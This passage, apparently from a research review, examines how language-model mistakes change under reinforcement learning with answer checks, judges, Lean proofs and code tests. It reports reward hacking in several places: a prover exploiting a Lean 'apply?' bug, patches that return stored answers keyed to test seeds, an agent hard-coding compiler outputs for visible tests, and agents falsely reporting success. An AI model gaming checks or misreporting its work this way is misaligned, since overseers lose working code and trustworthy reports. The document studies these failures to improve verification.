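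A shared developer can't explain the whole trend, because GPT-4o also caught fewer mistakes by stronger models from other companies. Shared training data might still make strong models alike, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, however, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while failures on the other three variants were rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine frontier judges carry only about as much information as two independent votes. Models that make different mistakes when answering a question may still accept the same wrong solution when judging it.

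The two explanations have different consequences for training. If similarity is the main cause, a policy's mistakes become harder to detect only when training makes the policy more like its judge, and using a judge from another model family would help. If the cause is coherence, training that removes careless slips will raise any judge's miss rate.

Errors in the benchmarks could also exaggerate the trend. When a reference answer is wrong, a strong model's correct solution is counted as a mistake, and a judge that accepts it is counted as missing that mistake. A weak model is more likely to be truly wrong on the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used several extra checks to avoid marking correct answers wrong, but all of them relied on the same references. Still, bad references alone are unlikely to explain the trend, because raising the miss rate from 32% to 83% would require about three-quarters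 of Qwen3-32B's recorded mistakes to be correct answers.

Controlling for difficulty leaves only problems that even the strongest model sometimes gets wrong, and the trend might be weaker or stronger on others. As a model trains, its mistakes also become more concentrated on harder problems, which is part of how they change. Reasoning judges caught fewer mistakes on hard problems, so with them this concentration would add to the rise in the miss rate.

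### From different models to one model in training

These comparisons are all between models that differ in size and training data as well as in ability. They show that a judge's miss rate can vary greatly depending on which model made the mistakes, but not that training one policy will raise the miss rate from the low end of that range to the high end. A short training run might barely change the policy's style of reasoning. But training against a judge selects for mistakes that this judge accepts, which could raise its miss rate more than a general gain in ability would.

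Lu and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after test by comparing base Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with versions trained further, including with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems but also accepted more of their own wrong answers, even though they became better at judging models from other families. When a model judged its own answers, training had changed both the writer and the judge, so its mistakes may have become more convincing, or it may have become more lenient toward them. Separating these effects requires a judge that stays frozen while the policy changes, as in the training runs where the judge's miss rate rises.

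*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats each mistake as having its own chance of being missed by the verifier. It concludes that developers must measure the verifier's miss rate on the model's own errors, because a verifier can do very well on artificial errors or errors from another model and still miss many of the model's own.

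## How do mistakes in mathematics change under reinforcement learning?

Several studies have sorted a model's mistakes by type before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the reward came from checking the final answer. Their results differ on which type of mistake decreases most. Other studies have graded the reasoning in solutions that pass this check and found that many correct answers depend on invalid steps.

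### Planning errors and execution errors

A solution can fail because its plan couldn't have worked or because the model made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training mainly reduces planning errors. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and MiMO models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the text-only models trained largely on competition problems.

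Wang and colleagues read failed attempts by hand, settled on four labels and had GPT-4o assign one to each failure. They gave GPT-4o the problem, a reference solution and the failed attempt, and told it to choose the label for the most important reason the answer was wrong. Three labels covered attempts that were unrelated to the problem, contained a slip in a concrete step such as a calculation or substitution, or followed a flawed plan. The fourth was for acceptable attempts, in case the checker had rejected a correct answer. They then merged the labels into planning errors and other errors.

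In every model Wang and colleagues tracked, the number of planning errors fell more than the number of other errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, other errors did not fall, although GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.6% to 77.6%. They suggest that this model may have become better at carrying out steps, but that carefully following a wrong plan still gives a wrong answer.

Allowing only one label per failure can also hide an improvement in execution. For example, suppose a model chooses a bad plan in 50 of 100 attempts and makes a slip in 30% of attempts, whatever the plan. If the labeller always treats a bad plan as the main reason for failure, it records 50 planning errors and 15 slips. After training, the model chooses a bad plan in only 20 attempts and makes a slip in 20%, so the labeller records 20 planning errors and 16 slips. The model slips a third less often, but the recorded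 count rises because the labeller only counts slips in attempts with a good plan, and there are now more of those.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, the set of high-school competition problems that MATH-500 comes from. Before and after training, each model wrote 64 solutions to every MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key steps in each reference solution, usually three or four, and counted a model's solution as having a valid plan if it included all of them. It then checked how often the solutions with valid plans carried out the steps correctly.

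Training improved execution at all three model sizes. It had a smaller effect on planning, which had less room to improve because even the smallest model found a valid plan for most problems. Among execution failures, elementary mathematical errors and basic logical errors, such as contradictions, became much less common. Errors in high-school mathematics hardly changed.

Qin and colleagues also looked at how solutions to 30 of the problems branched. On one problem, the 1.5B model's chance of a right answer depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", although the choice didn't affect the mathematics. They suggest that training makes a model less sensitive to such word choices but doesn't teach it new mathematics.

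The two studies probably conflict partly because their problems differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained on harder problems, where finding a workable method is more of an obstacle, and Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. The studies also label the same mistake differently. Wang and colleagues count flawed logic as a planning error, whereas Qin and colleagues count a contradiction or a conclusion that doesn't follow as an execution error. A fall in logical errors would therefore look like better planning in the first study and better execution in the second. Applying both sets of labels to the same failures would show how much of the disagreement comes from labeling.

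Both studies used small models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make few elementary slips on such problems, so they may make a different mix of mistakes.

### Why copying errors fall more than arithmetic errors

A third study, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used probability problems, for which the labels can be more specific. Each problem gave the model ten variables, each equal to 0 or 1, a diagram of which variables influence which, and tables of the probabilities. The model had to calculate the distribution of one variable. In association questions, someone observes the value of another variable. In intervention questions, someone sets that value from outside. Counterfactual questions combine the two by asking what would have happened under a different setting, given what someone actually observed.

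Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes with GRPO. They used the language model o4-mini to label derivation errors in the models' solutions to the same 80 problems of each type before and after training. These errors included wrongly assuming that two variables are independent and treating an intervention as an observation.

| Solutions with a derivation error, before → after training | 3B model | 7B model | 32B model |
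|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 80% → 41% | 40% → 16% | 5% → 5% |
| Association | 85% → 46% | 68% → 50% | 29% → 28% |
| Counterfactual | 93% → 79% | 94% → 89% | 84% → 78% |

The 7B model's accuracy rose from 51% to 90% on intervention questions and from 19% to 57% on association questions. Counterfactual questions stayed hard for every model, and Lu and colleagues never saw a model attempt the standard method for them, before or after training.

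The 3B model improved less than the table suggests. On intervention questions, the share of its solutions that made no attempt to sum over the other variables rose from 36% to 80%, and it often just stated an answer. The share with no derivation at all rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and o4-mini could not find a derivation error in those. Among solutions that did contain a derivation, the error rate fell from 82% to 57%. Before training, this model's attempts to work through the sums had rarely succeeded, so abandoning them reduced its reward very little.

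Lu and colleagues also used o4-mini to check for copying errors, in which the model takes a wrong number from the tables, and for arithmetic errors. Copying errors generally fell, but arithmetic errors fell only a little. The 7B and 32B models often answered association and intervention questions correctly despite an arithmetic error, probably because the reward compares answers after rounding them to two decimal places.

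One of the paper's sample solutions contains such an error. The model multiplies 0.22 by 0.51 and gets 0.1112 instead of 0.1122. Its final probability is therefore 0.5179 rather than 0.5189, but both round to 0.52. An error of 0.001 in the final result changes the rounded answer only about one time in ten. Copying the wrong probability usually changes the result much more, so the check catches it more often.

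Rounding could also explain why training reduced arithmetic errors so little, since training does little to correct slips that rarely lower the reward. If so, the error mix shifted toward mistakes the verifier misses. However, multiplying decimals without a calculator may just be hard for these models to improve at. A training run that required answers to four decimal places would test the rounding explanation directly. The error labels are also noisy. When the first author checked samples by hand, he agreed with o4-mini on 25 of 30 for derivation errors, 25 of 30 for copying errors and 23 of 30 for arithmetic errors.

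Lu and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that used the same answer check. They drew 32 solutions to each training problem from the 7B model, kept those with right answers and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Accuracy on intervention questions rose to 76%, compared with 90% under GRPO. GRPO also generally reduced all three kinds of error more, especially derivation errors. The fine-tuned model learned from one fixed batch of solutions, whereas GRPO kept drawing new attempts and penalized the ones that failed.

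### A right answer reached by an invalid step

An answer checker gives the same reward to any solution that reaches the right answer. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, give an example from the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The problem concerns two whole numbers, x and y, that satisfy

x − 1988y = n
11x + 27y = m

where n is even and m is odd. The question is which of x and y are even, with four options to choose from.

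The model multiplies the first equation by 11 and subtracts the second. This should give −21,895y = 11n − m, but the model writes −2,215y = 11n − m. It then concludes that y is odd, because 11n − m and 2,215 are both odd, and that x = n + 1988y is even. These conclusions are right because the argument only requires the coefficient to be odd, and the correct one, 21,895, is also odd. The solution earned the full reward despite the wrong equation and a block of invalid Python code at the end.

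To find such cases, Zhan and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B judge the reasoning behind right answers. It marked this solution as invalid. It accepted another solution to the same problem, although that solution states that 27y is always odd, which is false when y is even. The argument still holds because the solution later shows that 27y must be odd in this case. A strict grader would still reject it, so estimates of how often right answers have flawed reasoning depend on the grader's standards as well as on the model being graded.

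### How common flawed reasoning is

In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude judged 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which researchers often use as a starting point for training. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the samples with correct answers. An answer-based reward would therefore reinforce many flawed solutions from the first step of training.

The figure is higher on hard problems. Zhan and colleagues classed a training problem as easy if at least 75% of attempts reached the right answer, and as hard if 25% or fewer did. They also separated solutions with computer code from those without it.

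| Right answers with reasoning judged flawed | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 27% | 38% |
| Medium problems | 35% | 46% |
| Hard problems | 44% | 53% |

Because training shifts accepted outputs toward harder problems, flawed reasoning could become more common among right answers. If hard problems' share of right answers without code rose from 10% to 40%, with easy problems supplying the rest, the share with flawed reasoning would rise from about 28% to 34%. But the model's reasoning on hard problems might also improve as it learns to solve them, which would push that share down.

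Human graders found an even higher rate of right answers with flawed reasoning on olympiad-type problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models trained with rewards for right answers attempted 146 problems. They got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions had sound reasoning. In one group of 31 problems, they got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning. Solutions to such problems need careful justification, but a guess or a pattern seen in a few cases can produce the right number. The evaluation didn't include the same models before training, so it doesn't show whether training made flawed reasoning more or less common.

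Developers can try to remove correct solutions with flawed reasoning before the policy learns from them. *Beyond Correctness* uses a process reward model to rate the steps of correct solutions and drops the half with the lowest ratings. This removed 66% of the flawed solutions, only moderately better than the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. In that sample, the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning would fall from 26% to about 18%.

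Reusing old solutions might make the problem worse. Zhan and colleagues propose a method that stores successful attempts and trains the model on them again later. They warn that a flawed solution can earn reward and be stored, so that the model learns the same bad habit from it repeatedly. They noticed models adding unnecessary code to mathematical solutions, and solutions with code more often had flawed reasoning (see the table).

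Their remedy is to replay the solution in which the model was least uncertain about each next token, because valid solutions tended to have lower uncertainty. This gave an average accuracy of 48.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.0% for replaying the most uncertain solutions. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't directly show that flawed reasoning had been spreading.

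### Does training improve the reasoning behind right answers?

RLVR appears to make valid reasoning more common overall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR, scored higher than the original model at every K tested, up to 1,024. The paper also finds that reasoning improves from the early stages of training.

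The paper offers a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. The basic idea is that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use valid reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use invalid reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. Then 55% of all attempts earn a reward of 1. Under GRPO, the average advantage is about +0.7 for valid reasoning and −0.7 for invalid reasoning, so training shifts the policy toward valid reasoning.

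However, this is again an average over a whole class. If the model has one faulty shortcut that usually works, training will make that shortcut more common even while invalid reasoning as a whole declines.

A higher CoT-Pass@K also doesn't mean that a larger share of right answers have sound reasoning. If training doubles both the number of right answers with sound reasoning and the number with flawed reasoning, CoT-Pass@1 doubles, but the share of right answers with sound reasoning stays the same.

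A better test is to compare the two models' reasoning on problems that both answer correctly. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, did this for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, before and after GRPO training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o translated each solution into formal logic and looked for false premises, misapplied rules, calculation errors and wrongly formatted answers. A solution with none of these counted as coherent.

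On problems that both models answered correctly, the trained model's solutions were coherent more often than the starting model's, at rates of up to 96%. On problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its solutions were coherent. The starting model scores 0% on those problems only because the measure counts every solution with a wrong answer as a failure, regardless of how many of its steps were sound.

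The labels are also unreliable. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 57.8% on a test set of human-labelled solutions. Half of those solutions had no errors, so a labeller that never reported an error would have been right about half the time. Some of GPT-4o's failures were on formatting errors, which it handled poorly. The labels also depend on how much working a solution shows. In one example from GPT-4o's instructions, a solution gives the right price per acorn without showing the division, and this omission is labelled as a misapplied rule. Some of the gain in coherence may therefore come from the trained model writing out more of its steps.

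Samineni and colleagues call a solution coherent if the labeller found no error in its individual steps, but a coherent solution can still be invalid if the whole argument doesn't establish the answer. Their result suggests that training a small model on easy problems makes its successful solutions more coherent. It remains unclear whether training also makes them valid more often on hard problems, where flawed reasoning is most common.

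Reinforcement learning can reward the steps of a solution instead of only the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared the two approaches in small models and examined their reasoning on 45 questions. Models rewarded only for steps wrote solutions that differed in length from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, mostly because they were too long, compared with 3.6 steps for models rewarded only for answers. A smaller share of the answer-trained models' steps matched the reference reasoning, but this measure counts steps that earn a positive process reward, which the other models were trained to earn. A fair comparison needs a separate check of whether the steps are valid.

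### What formal proof leaves unchecked

Developers who want to reward valid reasoning can also train a model to grade written proofs, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, or have the policy write proofs in Lean. The Lean kernel would reject the wrong coefficient in the problem about x and y unless the policy could prove that equation. An accepted proof can then fail to solve the intended problem only if the formal statement doesn't match that problem, or if the harness (the surrounding software) reports success when the kernel hasn't properly checked the proof.

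*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, ICML 2026) reports automatic checks for faults in the statements of about 10,000 problems, drawn from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that make the theorem false or by showing that its assumptions contradict each other. The other findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. Several of the 13 versions also share problems, so these totals don't give the share of faulty problems. The checks also miss some faults because they can't decide whether a statement expresses the intended mathematics.

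Some faults make a problem easier. One statement requires a proof of an inequality but omits the second half of the original problem, determining when the two sides are equal. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. This covered zero, which is trivially a period of every sequence. The assumptions were therefore impossible to satisfy, and a prover could use the contradiction to prove anything.

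Lean's arithmetic can also change a problem's meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0 instead of an error. Unless the statement rules out such cases, these conventions can make the theorem false or much easier than the author intended.

Other faults make a problem impossible. In one ProverBench problem, x and y are integers satisfying x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and the goal is to prove that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3, where u = y − 2x. This fails for x = 0 and y = 1, which give u = 1 and x + u√3 = √3, not a power of 2 + √3. The original problem had swapped x and u, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have been false.

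The audit covers benchmarks, but training problems go through the same kind of translation and could have the same faults. Under GRPO, a statement with contradictory assumptions affects training most when the prover finds the contradiction in only some attempts. Those attempts earn a positive advantage, which may make the policy more likely to look for contradictions instead of proving the intended result.

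Faulty statements also distort measurements of progress, especially for weak provers. Suppose a set of 1,000 statements includes 20 with contradictory assumptions, and a prover solves all 20 of those but only 5% of the rest. It will then have 69 accepted proofs, and 29% of them prove nothing of interest. If training raises its success rate on the sound statements to 50%, that share falls to about 4%. Unlike a policy that can write new faulty programs, a prover working on fixed statements can only find ways to exploit more of the faulty statements already in the set. The audit found that correcting statements can either raise or lower a prover's score.

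Loopholes in the harness are a different risk because the policy may be able to use them on many problems. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in "apply?", a command that searches for a way to complete a proof. Lean sometimes reported success without the usual warning about a missing part, even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems.

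The audit treats these proofs as a sign that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs show that a trained prover can produce such exploits, but not how often it used the bug during training or whether training made it do so more often. To find out, researchers would need to recheck proofs from successive stages of training with the corrected version of Lean.

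A harness can also accept a bad proof without a bug in the kernel. The command "native_decide" lets Lean trust a compiled program's result, so any compiler error could allow a proof of a false theorem, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends banning or tightly restricting the command, checking which axioms each proof uses, and applying the strictest available checks when computing rewards. The Lean community has released a stricter proof checker called comparator that does much of this. It would not by itself have prevented the "apply?" bug, so developers also need to keep Lean up to date.

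## How do mistakes in code change when tests decide the reward?

Most model-written code has no formal proof of correctness, so developers usually reward a program for passing tests. Zhang measured the effect of errors that tests miss by training the same model with weak tests in some runs and much stronger tests in others.

### Training with weak and strong tests

A program earned reward in the "leaky" runs if it passed the original MBPP tests, and in the "hardened" runs if it passed the far more numerous extra tests from the extended set. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, the 250 training problems and the amount of computation. Zhang ran five runs of each kind with different random seeds. Each run had 400 GRPO steps and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

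The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, so all three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Zhang preregistered some of the results, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before the data existed. These results are the effect on new problems, the prediction of where accepted errors would occur, and the replication with the DeepSeek model. The bug count for the main model and most of the evidence about the mechanism are exploratory, and analyses chosen after seeing the data are more likely to pick up chance patterns.

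About 59% of programs earned reward in the leaky runs and about 50% in the hardened runs, a difference of 8.37 percentage points. To compare the models themselves, Zhang scored both groups on 292 new problems using the extra tests. The models from the hardened runs were only 0.20 points ahead. The additional reward in the leaky runs therefore came from easier tests, with no sign of greater ability.

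Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper confidence limit on the loss was 0.75 points. But training improved the models by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weak tests are harmless.

### Predicting which problems have accepted errors

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. Each problem's leakiness score was the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. During training, problems with higher scores tended to have a larger share of accepted errors among their rewarded programs. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

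The accepted errors were concentrated in a few problems. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of the rewarded programs that failed came from 18 problems.

A program that fails an extra test isn't necessarily wrong, because the test itself can be faulty, as the capital-letters tests were. Zhang therefore used written rules, approved by a person, to classify all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main model's leaky runs that had failed the extra tests. Of these, 47.57% had real bugs. The rest were correct but slow, or failed because of a problem with the tests.

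In one such case, the task specifies a whole number as input, but three of the extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0. In another, the task is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter, but the reference program also requires the other letters to be lowercase. A third task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, but one of the extra tests uses an empty expression, for which the task doesn't specify an answer.

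The estimated share of extra-test failures that were real bugs started at 68.84% and fell as the rules improved. Its 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures come from relatively few problems. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so the central estimate implies that about 7% of all rewarded programs had a real bug.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
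|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness score and accepted errors in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Difference in accepted-error share, flagged minus other problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Real bugs among rewarded programs that fail the extra tests | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with a passing program in which every passing program fails the extra tests | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

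The Llama figure for real bugs is the least certain of the three because Zhang checked those programs less thoroughly.

### When every passing program in a group is wrong

The last row of the table matters because GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage. If two programs pass and only one is correct, half of the positive signal goes to wrong code, and if neither is correct, all of the positive signal goes to wrong code.

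Zhang looked at training groups that contained both passing and failing programs. On problems where every passing program in the initial audit had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of these groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on problems where no passing program in the audit had failed the extra tests.

### Why accepted errors did not increase

Despite this signal, accepted errors didn't become a larger share of rewarded programs. In the main model, their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was also flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek model.

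In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang trained the two smaller models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each kind of test, and again found no growth in the share of groups whose passing programs were all wrong. The evidence is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

One explanation is that the models already made these mistakes before training. Zhang picked 11 problems on which accepted errors persisted and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among those from training. The models also didn't settle on one trick for passing the tests. On the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs with real bugs were all different.

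These results suggest that training with the weak tests mostly preserved existing mistakes. Other experiments address whether training can also teach new ones. The results fit the idealized filter, which keeps the ratio of correct to incorrect programs the same among those that pass on a given problem. On the leakiest problems, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong also had little room to rise, because about 95% of those in mixed groups already failed the extra tests.

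The runs may also have been too short for a change to appear. The totals in the paper imply about 6,400 programs per run, or roughly three groups of eight for each training problem, so a mistake on any one problem had few chances to earn reward. Even the 800-step runs, which reused the same training problems, only doubled that number.

All the training problems were short functions. The experiment can't rule out growth in larger models, on longer tasks or over much longer runs, such as those the Qwen team monitored.

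### Syntax, runtime and logic errors

There is little evidence on how the types of programming error change during training. The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from *Agnostics* (2025), which used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition problems in several less common programming languages. For OCaml, the comparison covered 100 test problems, with five programs for each from the untrained and trained models. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the bugs, and a program could have several.

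| Share of OCaml programs with each error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors | 55% | 35% |
| Misuse of built-in functions | 60% | 32% |
| Logic flaws | 18% | 25% |

The rise in logic flaws doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse. *Agnostics* points out that it is hard to tell whether an algorithm is sound when the program is full of syntax errors and calls to functions that don't exist. Removing these errors makes flaws in the algorithm easier to see, much as better planning can expose more slips in mathematics. The model was also still very weak at OCaml after training, when it solved 7% of the benchmark problems, up from about 1%.

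Models know Python much better, so their remaining mistakes are different. In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for passing tests and additional rewards for valid syntax, successful execution and similarity to a reference program. After training, the model scored 92.8% on syntax and 82.7% on execution, but solved only 50.3% of problems on the first attempt. If these averages cover the same programs, about two-thirds of the failed programs ran successfully but gave a wrong result. The extra rewards probably helped reduce syntax and runtime errors, so training on tests alone might leave more of them.

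Simple errors don't always decline steadily. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) tracked failures while training a model whose executable output controls a robot on ten benchmark tasks. In rounds 11 to 20 of training, fewer than five in 100 test attempts ended in a runtime error. That rate then rose to between 63 and 69 in 100 for much of the next dozen rounds, and the success rate eventually fell from 40 to 34 in 100.

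Success kept rising during the first rounds of the surge, so the overall score did not show the change at first. By round 64, runtime errors had fallen to 14 in 100 and success had risen to 84 in 100. *EmbodyAgent* attributes the improvement to a penalty for each error and to changes in how the training attempts were collected.

These studies describe all of a model's failures, but the ones that matter for a fixed verifier are those it accepts. A program with a syntax error normally can't pass any test, while one with a logic flaw can pass if the flaw affects only inputs that the tests leave out. A shift from syntax errors to logic flaws would therefore tend to raise the miss rate, but measuring the increase requires stronger tests than the ones used for reward.

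### Wrong fixes for real software problems

Tests can miss more in a large software project than in a short function, because there is more behaviour to check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each issue, and the tests come from the developers' own fix.

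In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without resolving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the developers' fix on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix on 22.4% of the tasks. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so on 57.8%.

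Both models saw part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without the partial fix, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 was 32%. Different behaviour can also be valid, so Rajan reports a stricter rate that counts only tasks where the difference affected an input described in the issue. This rate was 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the partial fix and 10.2% without it. On R2E-Gym, a set of software tasks built for training, Sonnet 4 found between two and four vulnerable tasks out of 16.

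A deliberate attack shows which patches the tests would accept, but not how often a model submits them. To estimate that, Rajan examined training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, in which every patch had passed its tests. Of 873 patches checked, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on an input described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of all the patches checked to be wrong. With other reviewers, the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

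The same method estimated that 5.4% of the fixes in R2E-Gym's training data were wrong, and 2.3% in a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces. These are shares of accepted patches, so they don't give the tests' miss rate. No person labelled the training patches, and the developers used the first two collections for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. But the tests selected those patches the same way a reward would.

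Some of the wrong fixes look like attempts to pass the tests by any means. One patch recognized the random seeds the test used and returned answers from a stored table. Other wrong fixes were partial or caused new faults. A patch for a login system removed the requirement for an encrypted connection, and another program loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

In two Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had made alongside the fix. A patch that did nothing to fix the issue could still earn full reward.

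Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests depend heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed that only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, but it used different attempts and a different rule for rejecting them.

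Tests for real projects also reject many correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, another training set, and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them could reject a valid fix. The evidence for each was a patch that followed the task description but failed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions. Training on these tasks rewards a policy for matching details that the description doesn't mention.

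Adding tests can introduce more faults of this kind. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches these faulty tests, but a test can pass this check and still not block the wrong patch.

### Features that work separately but not together

A program can also pass a test for each feature but fail when someone uses two features at once. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 tasks in which coding agents build a program from a specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

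The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one. They didn't train any models, but the agents revised their programs repeatedly, and some search methods kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests. The experiment therefore resembles best-of-N more than reinforcement learning.

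Every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for larger programs. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs had features that interacted in complicated ways, and some large ones divided neatly into parts.

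Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions, which grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. Part of the size effect may also come from thinner testing. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long tasks averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand.

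When building an SQL database, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

In the most extreme case, an agent tasked with writing a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and returned them when it recognized a test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

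Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Failures to combine features and mishandled edge cases were much more common, so the gap mostly measures incomplete programs rather than attempts to cheat.

More capable models had smaller gaps. This is compatible with the finding that judges miss a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, because the gap also depends on how many mistakes a program contains.

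Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gaps for several other tasks barely changed. Better tests can direct an agent toward a problem it can solve, but some combinations of features were too difficult for these agents.

Agents can also rely too much on their own checks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on long programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. The best model completed 18.5% of its attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking the program only against their own expectations.

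### What maintainers find in patches that pass

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also look for faults that tests don't normally measure. For *Research Update* (2025), staff at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two large open-source projects. Four had passed the developers' tests, which the model had not seen.

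| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing and failing patches differed in whether the main functionality worked, but other faults were about as common in both groups. The percentages are very rough because only four patches passed. Still, none of the four was ready to use, and METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average.

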